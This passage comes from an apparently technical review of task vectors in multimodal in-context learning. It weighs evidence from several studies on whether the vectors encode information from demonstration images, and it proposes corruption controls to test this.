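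Results from Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation. They tested the same kind of two-choice task without demonstrations, again with test classes that never appeared as training queries. One of their baselines, prompt tuning, adds 20 learned tokens to the prompt. With these tokens at the end, Qwen-VL scored 93.6% on flowers and 94.1% on birds. The model could therefore do the task from the query image and the two names once the learned tokens were added, so a gain from 55% to 78% doesn't require any use of demonstration images.

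Ma and colleagues' vectors raised Qwen-VL to 81.5% on flowers, 82.3% on birds and 80.5% on textures. They credit the method with capturing discriminative visual cues, but the same gains could come from the model making better use of what it already knows. Their baselines are also a little uncertain, because the scores they list for Idefics2 on flowers and birds without demonstrations are identical to those Huang and colleagues report with one demonstration per class.

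With Idefics2, STAVE did best on textures and flowers. *HiFICL*, another 2026 method, beat it by up to 1.7 points on birds with Idefics2 and on all three classification sets with Qwen-VL. HiFICL gives each attention head a few learned keys and values, which act like extra tokens to attend to. Different query tokens can then retrieve different mixtures of these values, so HiFICL could produce both shifts in the earlier example. Ding and colleagues suggest that this lets it add visual evidence suited to each query. That is plausible, but the evidence would have to come from general features of flowers or birds, since the test classes are new here too.

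If the species had made-up names, like those in Fast Open MiniImageNet, the model would need the demonstration images to do this task. Blanking those images before and after inserting the vectors would then show whether the vectors make the model compare pictures.

### Text and images can produce similar vectors

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) asked whether a task produces the same vector from text examples as from image examples. Their six tasks included naming a country's capital, an animal's Latin name and a food's colour. In the capital task, a text example pairs "Greece" with "Athens", and an image example replaces the word "Greece" with a picture.

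Their task vector is the hidden state in one layer at the token just before an answer. They extracted it from five examples, put it in the same place in a prompt that contained only a query image, and checked the first token of the answer. These are the average accuracies over the six tasks:

| Model | Image examples in the prompt (%) | Vector from image examples (%) | Text examples in the prompt (%) | Vector from text examples (%) |
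|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 43 | 31 | 18 | 51 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 18 | 20 | 9 | 31 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | – | – | 18 | 32 |

A vector made from text examples worked better on image queries than one made from image examples, and on Idefics2 this held in all six tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that image examples give noisier vectors because the model first has to recognise what each picture shows. The text vector's advantage over ordinary image prompts depends on a single task, naming an animal's young. Without that task, Idefics2 averages 49% with image examples in the prompt and 48% with the text vector.

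Vectors from the text-only language models on which two of the vision-language models are based worked slightly better still, at 52% on Idefics2 and 37% on LLaVA. For the same examples, the vectors of a language model and the vision-language model based on it had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. A text-only model has never processed an image, so its vector can't carry any image content, yet the vision-language model can use that vector to perform the task on an image.

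This experiment is the closest the literature comes to a corruption test, and it removes the demonstration images completely. It shows that a good task vector can be made without them when words can express the task. All six tasks can be stated as an instruction, such as "name the capital". The vector carries that instruction, and the model recognizes the country from the query image.

A vector shared by text and image examples would omit any visual detail that the text doesn't mention. For example, "Iris, answer A" doesn't record the shape of the petals, and "3 and 4, answer 12" doesn't record the colour of the clock's hands. The missing colour doesn't matter if the rule is to multiply the numbers, but the vector couldn't convey a rule that depends on it. On Idefics2, vectors from image examples scored 31%, compared with 43% for the same examples in the prompt, so compressing the examples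 lost useful information even on these simple tasks.

### Vectors that are mostly noise

Work on privacy gives indirect evidence about how much detail the vectors need. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) built task vectors that reveal almost nothing about any single example. They used differential privacy, which limits how much one example can affect the result. At ε = 1, the strength they mostly report, replacing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), apart from a tiny allowance for failure.

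One study divided 900 examples into 100 separate groups of nine, ran one prompt per group, and capped the length of each layer's recorded outputs at 1. It then averaged the outputs across groups and added random noise to produce private task vectors. On VizWiz, Qwen-VL scored about 35% without demonstrations, 54.6% with ordinary task vectors and 50.4% with the private ones. Most of the gain remained, so it can't depend on the details of any single photograph, though features common to many photographs could still contribute.

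The published settings suggest something stronger. With 32 layers and 100 groups, the standard formula for the noise on each number is

σ = (√32 / 100) · √(2 ln(1.25 / 0.00001)) ≈ 0.27.

A layer of Qwen-VL has 4,096 such numbers, so the noise in one layer has a length of about 0.27 × √4,096, or 17. The averaged vector it is added to has a length of at most 1. Ngong and colleagues used a tighter formula that requires somewhat less noise, but the noise would still be more than ten times as long as the vector.

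If their code follows these settings, the method overwrites the chosen heads mostly with noise and still gains 15 points. On flowers, the private vectors reached 96.2%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary ones. Ngong and colleagues suggest that scaling and noise may suppress extreme activations. Switching off the right heads may also produce much of the gain, and the labelled examples used to choose them may matter more than the demonstrations. Running the same head selection with pure noise would test this.

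### Why a fixed vector can hold a rule and lose the images

Averaging explains part of the loss. Suppose the output of a head in prompt t is r + eₜ, where r reflects the rule common to all prompts and eₜ the details of that prompt's images. If the details vary independently around zero, then

average = r + (1/T) · Σₜ eₜ,

and the second part shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With 100 prompts, it is about a tenth of its original size. The rule "multiply the two numbers" survives if every prompt follows it. The appearance of a particular clock doesn't. In the flower task, even the pairing of letters and species changes from prompt to prompt, so the average can't preserve it.

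A vector from a single prompt avoids this problem, and a few thousand numbers could describe a picture in some detail, but the model would still have to use that description. When the demonstrations are in the prompt, a token that represents a petal can attend to the petals in each earlier image, while a token for a leaf attends to the leaves. A fixed vector adds the same values to both tokens. This is enough to convey a rule that stays the same for every query, but not to compare the query with several stored pictures, because the relevant picture depends on the query.

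MimIC only partly overcomes this, because the query changes the size of its shift but not the direction. When Jiang and colleagues also fixed the size, IDEFICS-9B lost 1.7 points on VQAv2, 1.1 on OK-VQA and 2.4 on captions. The small losses suggest these tasks need little information that varies with the query. *Hyper-ICL* (2026) instead learns query-dependent adjustments to the attention scores, which is more flexible, but the model still has no demonstration images to attend to.

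### The missing control

A direct test would extract vectors from the same demonstrations with their images intact, then blank, then shuffled, and insert each version into the same queries. If the vectors from intact images performed no better than the others, the images would have contributed nothing. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison in their paper or its supplement, and the main experiments on LIVE, MimIC, sensitivity-aware vectors and STAVE don't include one either.

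Huang and colleagues came closest to testing whether the vectors carry what the images show. They replaced one of the four demonstrations in every prompt with one from another dataset. On VizWiz, Qwen-VL's score fell 2.2 points with task vectors and 1.0 with ordinary prompting; on OK-VQA, it fell 0.1 and 0.5. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on VizWiz, and the score with their vectors fell 0.7 points. Both tests changed the text along with the image and left three quarters of the demonstrations intact, so the small drops provide little evidence about the images.

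In such a test, it would be better to choose the attention heads once and use them for every version. If the researcher repeats the search for each version, the labelled examples used in the search may make up for what the corrupted vectors lack. For trained vectors, the loss should measure only how closely the model with the vectors imitates the model with demonstrations, since training on correct answers would also teach the rule.

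The earlier matched prompts, in which only the images show whether "?" means addition or multiplication, would suit this test. If the vectors carry what the images show, the model should answer "4 ? 3" with 7 when given a vector from the addition images and 12 when given one from the multiplication images. If the vectors carry only the format, the model will give the same answer with both.

Even success there would show only that the vector holds a rule inferred from the images. To test for image details, a researcher could build two sets of demonstrations with identical text, each using the name "dax" for a different dog of the same breed. The researcher would then insert the vector from one set, show the model a new photograph of one of the dogs, and ask whether it is the dax. Neither the text nor the breed gives the answer, so the model could do better than chance only if the vector held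 some information about how the dax looked.
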